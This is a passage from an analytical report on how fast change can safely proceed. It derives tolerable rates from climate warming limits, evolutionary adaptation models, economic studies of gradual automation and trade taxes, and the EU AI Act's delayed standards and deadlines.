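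These figures give a rough warming limit, because the speed a tree needs to keep up is proportional to the rate of warming. In the scenario, the planet warms by about 0.28°C per decade. A tree that spreads by 1,000 metres a year could, on average, follow warming of about 0.67°C per decade, and one that spreads by 100 metres a year could follow only 0.07°C. Both official limits would look cautious if trees spread as fast as the upper end of the old pollen estimates, but the DNA evidence suggests the limits are too permissive, at least for these trees on average terrain.

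The true limit may not be 0.07°C, for two reasons. Trees may have spread slowly after the ice age because the climate or soil held them back, in which case they can spread faster than they did then. The agreement with seed dispersal makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Mature trees can also survive for a long time in a climate where their seedlings fail, so a forest that falls behind doesn't die at once.

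### A critical rate from population genetics

Species can also adapt in place by evolving. Theorists have derived both the lag in this evolution and the largest gap a population can survive, which makes it possible to calculate a maximum rate of warming.

Lynch and Lande (1993), in *Evolution and Extinction in Response to Environmental Change*, consider a population whose members differ in a heritable trait, such as the temperature at which they grow best. At any time there is an optimum, a value of the trait with which individuals leave the most offspring. As the environment changes, the optimum moves at a steady speed. Individuals closer to it have more offspring, so the population's average follows. Each generation, it closes a fraction σ²/V of the gap, where

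- σ² is the heritable variation in the trait, measured as a variance, and
- V describes how forgiving the environment is. The larger V is, the less an individual suffers from being a given distance from the optimum.

If the optimum moves by k per generation, the population ends up trailing it by a steady distance, as institutions do in the simple model:

gap = k × V/σ²

Trailing has a price, because a population far from its optimum has fewer surviving offspring. Let ρ be its growth rate per generation when it sits exactly on the optimum. With a gap, the growth rate falls to

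ρ − gap²/(2V)

The population can sustain itself only as long as this is not negative, so the largest survivable gap is √(2Vρ). Setting the steady gap equal to this value gives the critical rate of environmental change:

k_c = √(2Vρ) ÷ (V/σ²) = σ² × √(2ρ/V)

The critical rate k_c has the same form as r = G/τ, where the tolerable gap G is √(2Vρ) and the adaptation lag τ is V/σ² generations. If the optimum moves faster than k_c for long enough, the population declines to extinction.

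Suppose the trait is preferred temperature in °C, with σ² = 0.5, V = 10 and ρ = 0.5. The lag is 10/0.5 = 20 generations and the largest survivable gap is √(2 × 10 × 0.5), or about 3.2°C. The critical rate is therefore 3.2/20 = 0.16°C per generation.

At 0.1°C of warming per generation, the population ends up trailing by 2°C, and its growth rate is still positive, at 0.3. At 0.2°C, it eventually trails by 4°C and its growth rate is −0.3, so it shrinks by about a quarter each generation. But a population that starts at the optimum takes about 30 generations to trail by more than 3.2°C, the point beyond which it can no longer replace itself. Until then, someone who only counts its members could easily conclude that the pace is sustainable.

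Climate limits are stated per decade, so a critical rate stated per generation has to be converted. A rate of 0.16°C per generation is 1.6°C per decade for a plant that reproduces every year and 0.08°C per decade for a tree with a generation time of 20 years. The inputs are invented, so the tree's limit is close to Rijsberman and Swart's only by coincidence. But the twentyfold difference between the two plants comes entirely from their generation times, so no single warming rate is critical for nature as a whole.

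Under the formula, doubling the heritable variation doubles the critical rate, while doubling the growth rate raises it by only about 40%, so heritable variation needs the more accurate measurement. It is also harder to measure than growth, and it can shrink as a population declines.

*Evolution and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Bürger and Lynch, 1995) added chance to the model. In a finite population, genetic variation fluctuates, the optimum may fluctuate around its trend, and a run of bad years can wipe out a small population that would have recovered on average. These effects lower the rate of change a population can survive. The critical rate is typically around a tenth of a standard deviation of the trait per generation, or less.

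The largest survivable gap in this model follows from biology, unlike WBGU's 5% of world output. Any larger gap leads to extinction, so a sensible policy would keep the gap well below that maximum. People would still have to choose the safety margin and decide which species they were prepared to lose.

### Why the temperature ceiling survived

For a while, governments limited both the level and the rate of warming. In 1991, the Dutch government adopted a ceiling of 2°C, a speed limit of 0.1°C per decade and a maximum sea-level rise of 50 cm (Heij, Strengers and colleagues, 2005, *Limits to warming*). The European Union adopted the 2°C ceiling in 1996, but no speed limit. The Paris Agreement of 2015 likewise limits only the level of warming, to well below 2°C, with efforts to keep it to 1.5°C.

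The limit on the speed of warming was dropped even though it wasn't redundant. Swart and colleagues calculated how much the world could emit in 2010 and still meet the EU's goal later, assuming that emissions could fall by at most 2% a year. With only the temperature ceiling, no cuts were necessary before 2010, or perhaps even 2020, because later reductions could make up for the delay. Early emissions mattered a great deal once they added the speed limit. Because the climate responds slowly, they allowed warming to exceed this limit for two decades. With a limit of 0.15°C per decade, industrialised countries could let their emissions rise to about 5% above the 1990 level by 2010, if emissions in developing countries followed a middling path, but with a limit of 0.1°C, they would have had to cut them by more than 40%.

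Speed limits were probably unattractive to governments because a strict one required deep cuts within about a decade, while a ceiling on temperature let them promise action later. But Swart and colleagues also found that if emissions followed their usual course until 2010, no path to the EU's goal would remain. WBGU likewise estimated that the world could carry on as before for about 25 years, but would then have to cut emissions by some 40% within a few years.

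The details of a speed limit on warming were also open to negotiation. In the calculation with a limit of 0.15°C per decade, global emissions in 2010 could be as high as 12.4 billion tonnes of carbon. Raising the limit to 0.2°C increased this maximum to 14.4 billion tonnes. Keeping the limit at 0.15°C but letting the world exceed it for three decades instead of two increased it to 16.7 billion tonnes, so a negotiator who wanted higher emissions could have gained more from the longer exemption than from the higher limit.

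The warming rate was also hard to measure. In 1995, WBGU put the current rate at about 0.07°C per decade, while Swart and colleagues gave an observed rate of 0.13°C per decade for the 1970s and 1980s. The first figure was within a limit of 0.1°C per decade, but the second already exceeded it. Natural variation can dominate over a single decade. Measuring over a longer interval gives a steadier figure but means a violation is detected later. Petschel-Held and colleagues accepted that this variability limited the usefulness of their window in its existing form.

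There was also less research to support a speed limit. Heij and colleagues, who reviewed the science behind the 2°C target for Dutch politicians, thought the rate of warming might well matter but left it out because too few studies were available. The 2°C ceiling had no precise scientific basis either. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues describe it as a political consensus on what policymakers considered achievable and tolerable.

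A temperature ceiling is easier than a speed limit to translate into a quantity that governments can divide up, because eventual warming depends largely on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted, whereas the speed of warming depends on when it is emitted. In WBGU's scenario, the ceiling alone limited future emissions to about 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon over the long run. With the speed limit and a smooth, feasible path, Petschel-Held and colleagues found that the world could emit about 370 billion tonnes of this by 2050 and 585 billion by 2100. WBGU later recommended a budget of no more than 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels until 2050, for a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C.

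A ceiling on total warming can replace a speed limit only if a species can survive all the warming the ceiling allows at once. In the worked example, the population can survive a gap of 3.2°C. If total warming stops at 2°C, the gap can never exceed 2°C, even if all the warming happens overnight, so a speed limit adds nothing to the population's chances of survival. A species that can survive a gap of only 1°C may be unharmed by 2°C of warming over several centuries but die out if the same warming happens over a few decades, so the ceiling alone doesn't protect it.

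A speed limit alone does not cap total warming. Warming of 0.1°C per decade adds up to 5°C in 500 years, and some harms depend on the total. Sea level, for example, keeps rising long after temperatures stabilise because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly. WBGU's combination of a speed limit and a ceiling covers harms from both the rate and the amount of warming, but it needs more numbers that nobody can derive from science alone.

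The planet is now warming faster than either proposed limit. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) estimates that human activity warmed it by 0.27°C per decade between 2015 and 2024, and by 1.36°C since the late nineteenth century. That leaves 0.64°C before the 2°C ceiling. If we ignore small differences in the pre-industrial baseline, WBGU's formula now gives a limit of 0.2 × √0.64, or 0.16°C per decade. The current rate is about 70% higher.

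## Economic models of how gradually to open trade or automate

Warming has few benefits, so a limit on its speed can leave them out. Slowing the arrival of cheap imports or labour-saving machines, however, postpones their benefits. Economists who study how fast a country should open to trade or automate therefore look for the pace at which the benefits lost to one more year of delay would equal the harm it prevents, rather than the fastest pace that workers can bear.

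### Workers who are slow to change jobs

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, divide the economy into "islands", each of which stands for a type of job or product. At first all workers earn the same wage, which we can set to 1. Then a machine or a foreign exporter becomes able to do the work of some islands more cheaply, and its costs fall further every year. Workers who stay on such an island have to compete with it, so their wage falls to

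wage = (1 + tax) / A

where A is the productivity of the new technology and the tax is what the government charges on its use. Each year a constant share of the workers on disrupted islands finds work elsewhere. In the long run everyone has moved and earns more than before. The losers are the people who are still on a disrupted island when the wage drops, and a faster shock catches more of them there.

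A temporary tax props up their wages while they look for other work, but it also makes production less efficient. Lehr and Restrepo show that the best tax at any time is

tax = sum over all islands of (W/M) × (v − 1) × e

where

- W is the total wages of the workers on the island,
- M is what firms spend on the new technology,
- v is how much an extra dollar is worth to those workers, relative to the population average, and
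- e is the percentage by which their wage falls when firms use 1% more of the technology.

Suppose W equals M, an extra dollar is worth 20% more to the workers on a disrupted island than to the average person, and e is 0.4. The island's contribution to the tax is then 1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. As workers leave, W shrinks, so the tax eventually falls to zero.

Lehr and Restrepo infer how quickly workers leave from how long their losses last. By 2007, the wages of Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had grown by 16% less than those of comparable workers. Their model reproduces this when only 2.7% of the affected workers move each year. Another 2% a year are replaced by new workers, who start on an undisrupted island. The value of v is determined by how much the affected workers cut their spending, but there is no reliable evidence on this, so Lehr and Restrepo calculate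 the taxes under four assumptions about whether workers can borrow and whether they can insure each other against moving late.

| | Automation of routine jobs, US | Chinese imports, US | Trade opening, Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected workers who move each year | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Affected share of the workforce | 28% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Their welfare loss without the policy | 1–3% | 10–12% | 10–12% |
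| Welfare gain of everyone else | 8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Best initial tax or tariff | 7–16% | 6–15% | 6–14% |
| Best later tax or tariff | 2.5% by 2010 | 2% by 2005 | 1–5% by 2020 |
| What the policy gains affected workers (percentage points) | 2–4 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| What it costs everyone else (percentage points) | 1–2 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.1–0.2 |

The automation tax starts in 1986 and the import tax in 1991. For both, the later figure comes from the assumptions that give the lowest taxes. The Colombian tariffs are measured above the country's final tariff level. Lehr and Restrepo's introduction gives narrower ranges for the early years, of 7.5 to 10% for automation and 5 to 10% for imports.

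Workers who competed with Chinese imports moved to other work more slowly than workers in routine jobs and lost far more, yet the best tax on imports is about as high as the one on automation and should be phased out sooner. This is partly because buyers switch easily between domestic and foreign goods, so a tax on imports raises wages less, and partly because the affected group is much smaller. A rule based only on how slowly workers move would have slowed imports more than automation.

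Colombia cut its average nominal tariff on manufactured imports from 40% to about 13% within two years of starting its reform in 1990. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, such a quick reform is right only if about 20% of affected workers can move each year, and they estimate that 3% can. The government had planned to go slowly but sped up because it feared that firms wouldn't believe in a gradual reform and that opponents might stop it halfway, risks that the model leaves out.

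Two other complications have opposite effects on the best pace of change. A tax that keeps wages up also weakens workers' incentive to leave the affected jobs, so slowing the change lengthens the adaptation lag. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the tax on automation fades faster and in some cases turns into a subsidy by 2020. The model also doesn't limit how many workers can move each year, since the same percentage moves however many are trying to. If retraining places are scarce, a slower pace has a larger benefit than the model implies. Lehr and Restrepo consider this an important argument for gradualism but leave it for future work.

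### Why a long lag may justify no delay

A simpler version of the problem, with invented numbers, makes the role of the lag easier to see. Suppose a government can announce a technology now and admit it later, all at once. Workers leave the threatened jobs at a steady rate, with an average lag of τ years, whether or not the technology has arrived. Let B be the yearly benefit to everyone else once it arrives. Let H be the yearly harm to the threatened workers if it arrives today, with each dollar weighted by how much it matters to them. If we ignore discounting, the best delay is

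delay = τ × ln(H/B)

and zero if H is smaller than B.

Suppose the technology would earn others $8 billion a year and cost the threatened workers $6 billion a year, and a dollar matters twice as much to those workers. Then H is 12 and B is 8. With a lag of 20 years, the best delay is about eight years. By then a third of the workers have left and the weighted harm has fallen to 8, so a longer delay would lose more in benefits than it would prevent in harm. If a dollar matters equally to everyone, H is only 6, and the best delay is zero even if the lag is a century.

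The formula r = G/τ has no term for B, the benefit of faster progress. Nardo argues for a limit of 0.2 OOM a year by assuming that this benefit is zero, which would make almost any harm a reason to wait.

Delaying the use of a technology also differs from slowing its improvement. A small tax raises revenue and discourages only uses that were barely worthwhile, whereas slower technical progress makes every use more expensive without raising revenue. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if automation technology had advanced 50% more slowly, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even without a tax to protect workers. A similar slowdown for Chinese imports would have lowered welfare by 0.05%. With the best taxes in place, faster progress always raises welfare in their model, because the government can use the tax to reproduce any slower path.

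This is a serious objection to deriving a rate of AI capability growth from labour-market lags. But it doesn't apply to misuse or loss of control, because the only harm in the model is lost wages, and a tax on use would not deter an attacker.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Lehr and Restrepo justify a tax on grounds of fairness, because a dollar matters more to people who have lost income. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) find that even a government that doesn't care about equality has a reason to slow automation.

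In their model, firms can automate one of two groups of occupations. Workers in that group get only occasional chances to switch to the other, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and permanently lose some productivity when they move. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but lenders limit how much they can.

The firm adds automation until the gains and costs over time balance:

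sum over all years of Q × Δ = 0

Here Δ is the extra output in a given year from a little more automation, minus its cost, and Q is what a dollar in that year is worth today at the market interest rate. The gains come mostly in later years, after workers have moved to jobs where they are more productive. For any person, the value today of a dollar in year t is

e^(−dt) × u′(c_t) / u′(c_0)

where d is the rate at which people discount the future and u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who spends c. For people who can borrow and save freely, this equals Q. It is lower for displaced workers who have hit their borrowing limit. Suppose such a worker can spend 80 now and 100 in ten years, and the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to spending. Compared with someone whose spending stays flat, the worker values the later dollar 20% less. The firm doesn't take this into account,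 so it automates too much, and the damage to wages comes just when displaced workers most need the money.

In principle, a tax on automation could make displaced workers better off without harming anyone. The government would also have to discourage some of them from moving to other occupations, to protect wages there.

Beraja and Zorzi estimate the effects with a richer model that matches American wages since 1980. Without intervention, automation has a half-life of 16 years, the time it takes to get halfway to its final level. The best policy lengthens this to 22 years, which slows automation by about 27%. The tax starts at roughly 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain 0.80% in welfare, other current workers lose 0.19% and future generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. An earlier working paper by Beraja and Zorzi estimated an overall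 gain of 4%, twenty times as much, so the advice to slow automation is more reliable than the estimated size of the benefit.

Here, a longer lag does not always strengthen the case for slowing automation. This reason for slowing it disappears if workers can change occupation at once, because their income has no temporary dip to bridge, and also if they can never change, because their income will not recover and they have nothing to borrow against. A government that cares about equality might still want to help them in either case. Beraja and Zorzi expect the effect to be weaker for AI that processes language than for robots, automated checkouts and self-driving vehicles, because language AI tends to affect skilled, better-paid workers who can borrow more easily.

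### Waiting to learn whether a technology is dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models uncertainty about disasters, rather than displaced workers, as a reason to wait. In the model, a new technology improves faster than the old one, but nobody knows at first whether it has disastrous uses. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and society learns this whether or not it uses the technology. If a disaster does strike, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability.

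In the version they use for their numbers, a sector should switch as soon as

N − O > p × λ × η × [O/(d − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N/(d − g_N)]

The left side is this year's gain, the output N with the new technology minus the output O with the old one. The right side is the expected loss. Its first three factors are the current probability p that the technology is disastrous, the yearly chance λ that a disaster then strikes, and the chance η that the sector is stuck. The bracket adds up all future losses, which are the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage (δ times N) exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate is d, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

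Acemoglu and Lensman start with two equally productive technologies and a 20% probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster happens, it arrives after 20 years on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors are stuck. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

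The faster technology should spread more slowly because it has a smaller d − g_N, the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. The discounted sum of all future damage is 71 times this year's damage at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%, because at 3.8% the damage grows almost as fast as people discount it. The benefits also grow, but when most of them lie in the distant future, a delay of a few years sacrifices only a small part of them.

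This result is sensitive to the discount rate. If we raise it from 4% to 6% with everything else the same, the condition gives full adoption after about 31 years for the slower technology and 24 years for the faster one, so the order reverses. The model also can't handle growth faster than the discount rate, so it can't be applied to the explosive growth that many advocates of pacing fear. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth always calls for faster adoption.

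The lag in this model is the time society needs to find out whether the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up this learning, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. Unregulated firms would adopt it too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that differs by sector could correct this. A uniform tax can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, which is a problem because the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors are free to adopt the technology while high-risk sectors have to wait until a set date. Their model treats the technology's growth as fixed, so they, too, derive a pace of adoption and not a target for capability growth.

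### Newer models of advanced AI

A steady pace of capability growth might not protect workers, according to a model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) of firms that can combine people and machines in any proportion. If mixed teams are more productive than the average of all-human and all-machine firms, employment changes gradually as AI improves. If they are less productive, the outcome depends on whether all-human or all-machine firms produce more per dollar. The economy can then jump from full employment to full unemployment when a slight improvement in AI puts machines ahead. Limiting the rate of capability growth would delay this jump without making it more gradual.

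The best time to tax also changes. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the government taxes automation from the start and then phases the tax out. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, and warns that this could happen soon. A government following this rule would time the tax by workers' job choices rather than by the number of years since the technology arrived.

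In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the problem is that laid-off workers buy less. Each of N competing firms bears only 1/N of the demand that its own automation destroys, so all of them automate too much. The best tax per automated task is

tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

where ℓ is the total loss of demand. With ten firms, the tax charges each for the nine tenths of the loss that falls on its rivals. No adjustment lag appears in the formula. To collect the tax, the government would have to observe how much each firm automates, though records of AI purchases may make this easier.

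### Compensating the losers

If governments could pay exactly the people who lose from a new technology, they would not need to slow it to protect them. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the best tax on technology would then be zero at all times. Beraja and Zorzi likewise find that sufficiently generous, targeted payments would remove the inefficiency that justifies slowing automation in their model.

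In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone lost a job to technology or for another reason. The US has tried to make this distinction for trade with its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, which offers extended unemployment insurance, retraining subsidies and wage insurance. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar of labour income lost to import competition, payments from the programme rose by less than a cent.

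General programmes reach more people, but they also pay people whose jobs are safe and who might work less as a result. When Lehr and Restrepo let the government choose taxes on technology and income support together, it raises the income tax rate by only about one percentage point and barely changes the tax on technology. However, if the tax and benefit system already replaces 17% of lost income, as they estimate for the US, the best taxes on automation are lower and end sooner.

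Beraja and Zorzi estimate that to help displaced workers as much as the automation tax does, the government would have to give them an average of about $20,000 each in wage supplements. The total cost would be orders of magnitude larger than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance. But slowing automation also makes other workers and future generations worse off, and those losses don't appear in any budget.

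Compensation could also work for AI, according to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate AI's Impact on Inequality* (2026). A tax on workers whose skills complement AI can keep the wages of workers replaced by AI at their former level, and the taxed workers are still better off than before because total output rises. But the required tax rate changes with AI's productivity, and if AI becomes productive enough, the rate rises throughout the transition. A legislature that needs years to revise a tax would then fall behind on compensation as well.

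None of this helps with the disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where a single representative household bears all the damage, so there are no winners who could pay the losers.

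## The EU AI Act and steps that wait for one another

In the economic models, workers have a single lag. A new law, however, passes through several institutions before it changes what people do, and each institution has its own lag. The European Union's AI Act is useful for studying how these lags combine because many of its steps had official deadlines.

Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies that provide these systems must, among other duties, manage the risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible.

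### The steps and their deadlines

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amended it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

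The Act describes these duties in general terms, so companies need technical standards that spell out how to meet them. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the matching part of the Act.

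Meanwhile, each member state has to set up authorities that supervise the market and designate assessment bodies. These bodies check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, and may check only the types of AI they are designated for.

| Step | Has to wait for | Original deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The proposal of April 2021 | None | In force on 1 August 2024 |
| Technical standards | The law, though drafting began earlier | April 2025 | First standard adopted in July 2026, the rest unfinished in October 2026 |
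| Official recognition of standards | Each finished standard | None | First standard recognised on 14 October 2026 |
| National authorities | The law | August 2025 | Work still under way in October 2026 |
| Assessment bodies | National authorities | None | Existing product-safety bodies can fill in until January 2028 |
| Company compliance | Standards, guidance and, for some systems, assessment bodies | August 2026 and August 2027 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
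| Enforcement | National authorities and the start of the duties | August 2026 and August 2027 | Postponed with the duties |

The standards fell furthest behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the complexity of the task and the search for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

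CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures the two bodies resorted to in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the end of 2026 as the new target. A draft that passed its consultation vote could skip the final vote. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

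The first standard to complete the process covers quality management. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went out for consultation that same month. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its official recognition to 14 October. CEN and CENELEC therefore delivered it more than 14 months late, and the Commission took another three months. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the standard helps companies with only one article of the Act.

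Governments were late too. Member states were supposed to have regulators in place by August 2025, according to Euronews (2025). More than a year later, the legal consultant Andres Ojaver said member states were still establishing market surveillance authorities (Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026)). The Commission also missed its deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk (IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*). It published a draft on 19 May 2026, less than three months before the duties for those systems were due to start (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*).

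### How the Digital Omnibus moved the duties

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025 to fix these problems by amending the Act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU (2026) took its decision on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The European Parliament and Council explain in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the standards and the national authorities were both late, and that compliance would have been much more expensive without a delay.

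For the first group of uses, the postponement is shorter than the delay in the standards. Under the original plan, companies would have had the standards at the end of April 2025 and 15 months to apply them. If CEN and CENELEC meet their new target, the standards will be 20 months late, but the duties will start only 16 months later than planned. Companies would then have 11 months to apply the standards, or about eight if the Commission again needs three months to recognise them.

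Any further delay in the standards would shorten this period for companies. The new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches* reports that the Commission had originally proposed linking the duties to the availability of standards, with a latest possible date. Such a link protects companies from a late standard, but it also lets one slow committee hold up the law.

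The 16 months are also partly a political choice. A company can comply without an official standard, but it must then show for itself that it meets the Act's general wording. Industry groups campaigned for more time. One of them, Chamber of Progress, is quoted by IAPP as arguing that policymakers should give companies the same breathing room they had given themselves. The lag of six and a half years from April 2021 to December 2027 therefore includes the effects of this bargaining as well as the time the work required.

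### The critical path

Project managers work out how long a set of connected steps takes by finding the critical path, the longest route through the steps from start to finish. Each route is a serial chain, so the durations of its steps add up. A step that needs two routes can't start until the slower one is finished.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature takes two years to pass a law. Developing standards then takes two years. Meanwhile, governments spend one year setting up authorities, which need another six months to designate assessment bodies. Once the standards and assessment bodies are ready, companies take a year to comply and inspectors take a year to complete their first round of checks.

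- The route through the standards takes 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 years.
- The route through the authorities takes 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 5.5 years.

The first route is the critical path, so the end-to-end lag is six years. Adding up all the durations would overstate it as 7.5 years. With a tolerable gap of 15 points, a six-year lag allows 2.5 points of AI progress a year, while a 7.5-year lag would allow 2.

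The authorities have six months of slack, so they can be that late without delaying completion, while every month lost on the standards delays it by a month. But finishing the standards a year early would save only six months, because the authorities would then be ready last. The EU may face the same problem, since speeding up the standards helps less if many countries still have nobody to enforce the rules.

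The example treats each duration as certain. Now suppose that the standards are equally likely to take one year or three, so that they still take two on average. Likewise, the authorities and assessment bodies together take one year or two, which averages 1.5. If the two routes are independent, there are four equally likely cases:

| Standards | Authorities and assessment bodies | Wait until both are ready |
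|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 years | 2 years | 3 years |

The average wait is 2.25 years, longer than the average for either route alone, because a quick result on one route saves no time if the other is slow. A planner who calculates the total wait from each institution's average lag will therefore usually underestimate it.

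The error grows with the number of parallel steps. If a company needed all six of the delayed drafts, and each was independently equally likely to take one year or three, the chance of having them all after one year would be 1 in 64. The average wait would be almost three years, even though each draft takes two on average. In practice, the drafts come from the same committee, so they are likely to be late together, which brings the average wait back towards two years. But the same experts also have to split their time among the drafts, so the work doesn't run fully in parallel.

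Another way to shorten the critical path is to start a step before the previous one is finished, as vaccine developers did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The European Commission tried this when it requested standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. The committee gained time, but the Commission had to revise its request in 2025 to match the law as adopted.

### Why a six-year lag can allow a new rule every two years

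It is tempting to conclude that a chain that takes six years can absorb one change every six years. This is wrong if each institution starts on the next change as soon as it has passed on the last one. In the example, the legislature is free again after two years. It can begin a second law, B, while the standards committee works on the first, A:

| Years | Legislature | Standards and authorities | Companies | Inspectors |
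|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A | | | |
| 2–4 | B | A | | |
| 4–5 | C | B | A | |
| 5–6 | C | B | | A |
| 6–7 | D | C | B | |
| 7–8 | D | C | | B |

Law A is fully in effect after six years, B after eight and C after ten. Each law has an end-to-end lag of six years, the length of its critical path. But a law takes full effect every two years, because throughput depends only on the slowest stages, which take two years each.

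If each law can deal with 10 points of AI progress, the chain can handle 5 points a year. Assuming one law every six years would give only 1.7 points a year, a third of the true figure.

The lag can still limit AI progress when throughput is high. If every law reflects the state of AI when work on it began, just before law B takes effect the newest law in force is based on AI as it stood eight years earlier. A tolerable gap of 15 points therefore allows only 1.9 points of progress a year, well below the throughput of 5. With a tolerable gap of 60 points, the lag would allow 7.5 points a year, and throughput would become the limit. If AI then progressed by more than 5 points a year, unfinished work would pile up, as it has at the US National Vulnerability Database.

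The two limits have different remedies. If companies complied in six months instead of a year, the lag would shrink, but the chain would still produce only one law every two years. A second legislature and a second standards committee working on alternate laws would double the output without shortening the lag.

The staged chain works only if each institution is free to take the next job, and in the EU this is doubtful. On 30 September 2025, the technical board postponed all new proposals for AI standards that were not directly linked to the Commission's request, though it acknowledged that some met a real market need. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, work on the postponed proposals can't begin until the consultation on the requested standards is over and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments.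 The committee therefore couldn't start on something new while it waited for a consultation to end.

Some institutions also work on several stages. The Commission proposes laws, requests standards, reviews them and writes guidance for companies. If the same officials spend two years on standards and then a year helping companies apply them, they can take on a new law only once every three years, even though neither task takes more than two.

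In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council want the Commission to request a further set of standards that combines the AI Act with the laws on particular products. These are supposed to build on the first set, so they can't be finished before it. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had also not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models by October 2026. The reason may be that the standards bodies are at capacity, or that the Commission prefers the code of practice it already has for those models.

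### When the technology changes before the work is done

As the AI Act shows, finished work may have to be redone, and neither the lag nor the throughput accounts for this. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, which suited software built for a single purpose. But ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could be used for almost anything. Legislators had to rework the draft in 2023, and the final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models.

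Lawmakers kept reworking the law after they adopted it. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They cited technological and social developments since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems.

A simple formula shows how rework affects the lag. Let T be the number of years of work in the chain if nothing changes, D the number of years between disruptive changes in the technology, and w the extra work that each change causes, also in years. In every D years, the institutions do D years' worth of work but only get D − w years closer to the end. They finish after

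T ÷ (1 − w/D) years

If the work takes six years and each change adds one year of rework, a change every four years lengthens the lag to eight years, and a change every two years to twelve. If changes come every year, the institutions never finish.

The lag therefore depends on the rate of AI progress, which complicates the calculation of a target rate. Suppose a disruptive change comes with every 10 points of capability, and leave out the wait between successive laws to keep the numbers simple. A six-year lag and a tolerable gap of 15 points seem to allow 2.5 points a year. But at that rate a disruptive change comes every four years, the lag grows to eight years and the gap reaches 20 points. Only at 2 points a year do the numbers fit together:

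- Disruptive changes come every 10 ÷ 2 = 5 years.
- The lag is 6 ÷ (1 − 1/5) = 7.5 years.
- The gap is 2 × 7.5 = 15 points.

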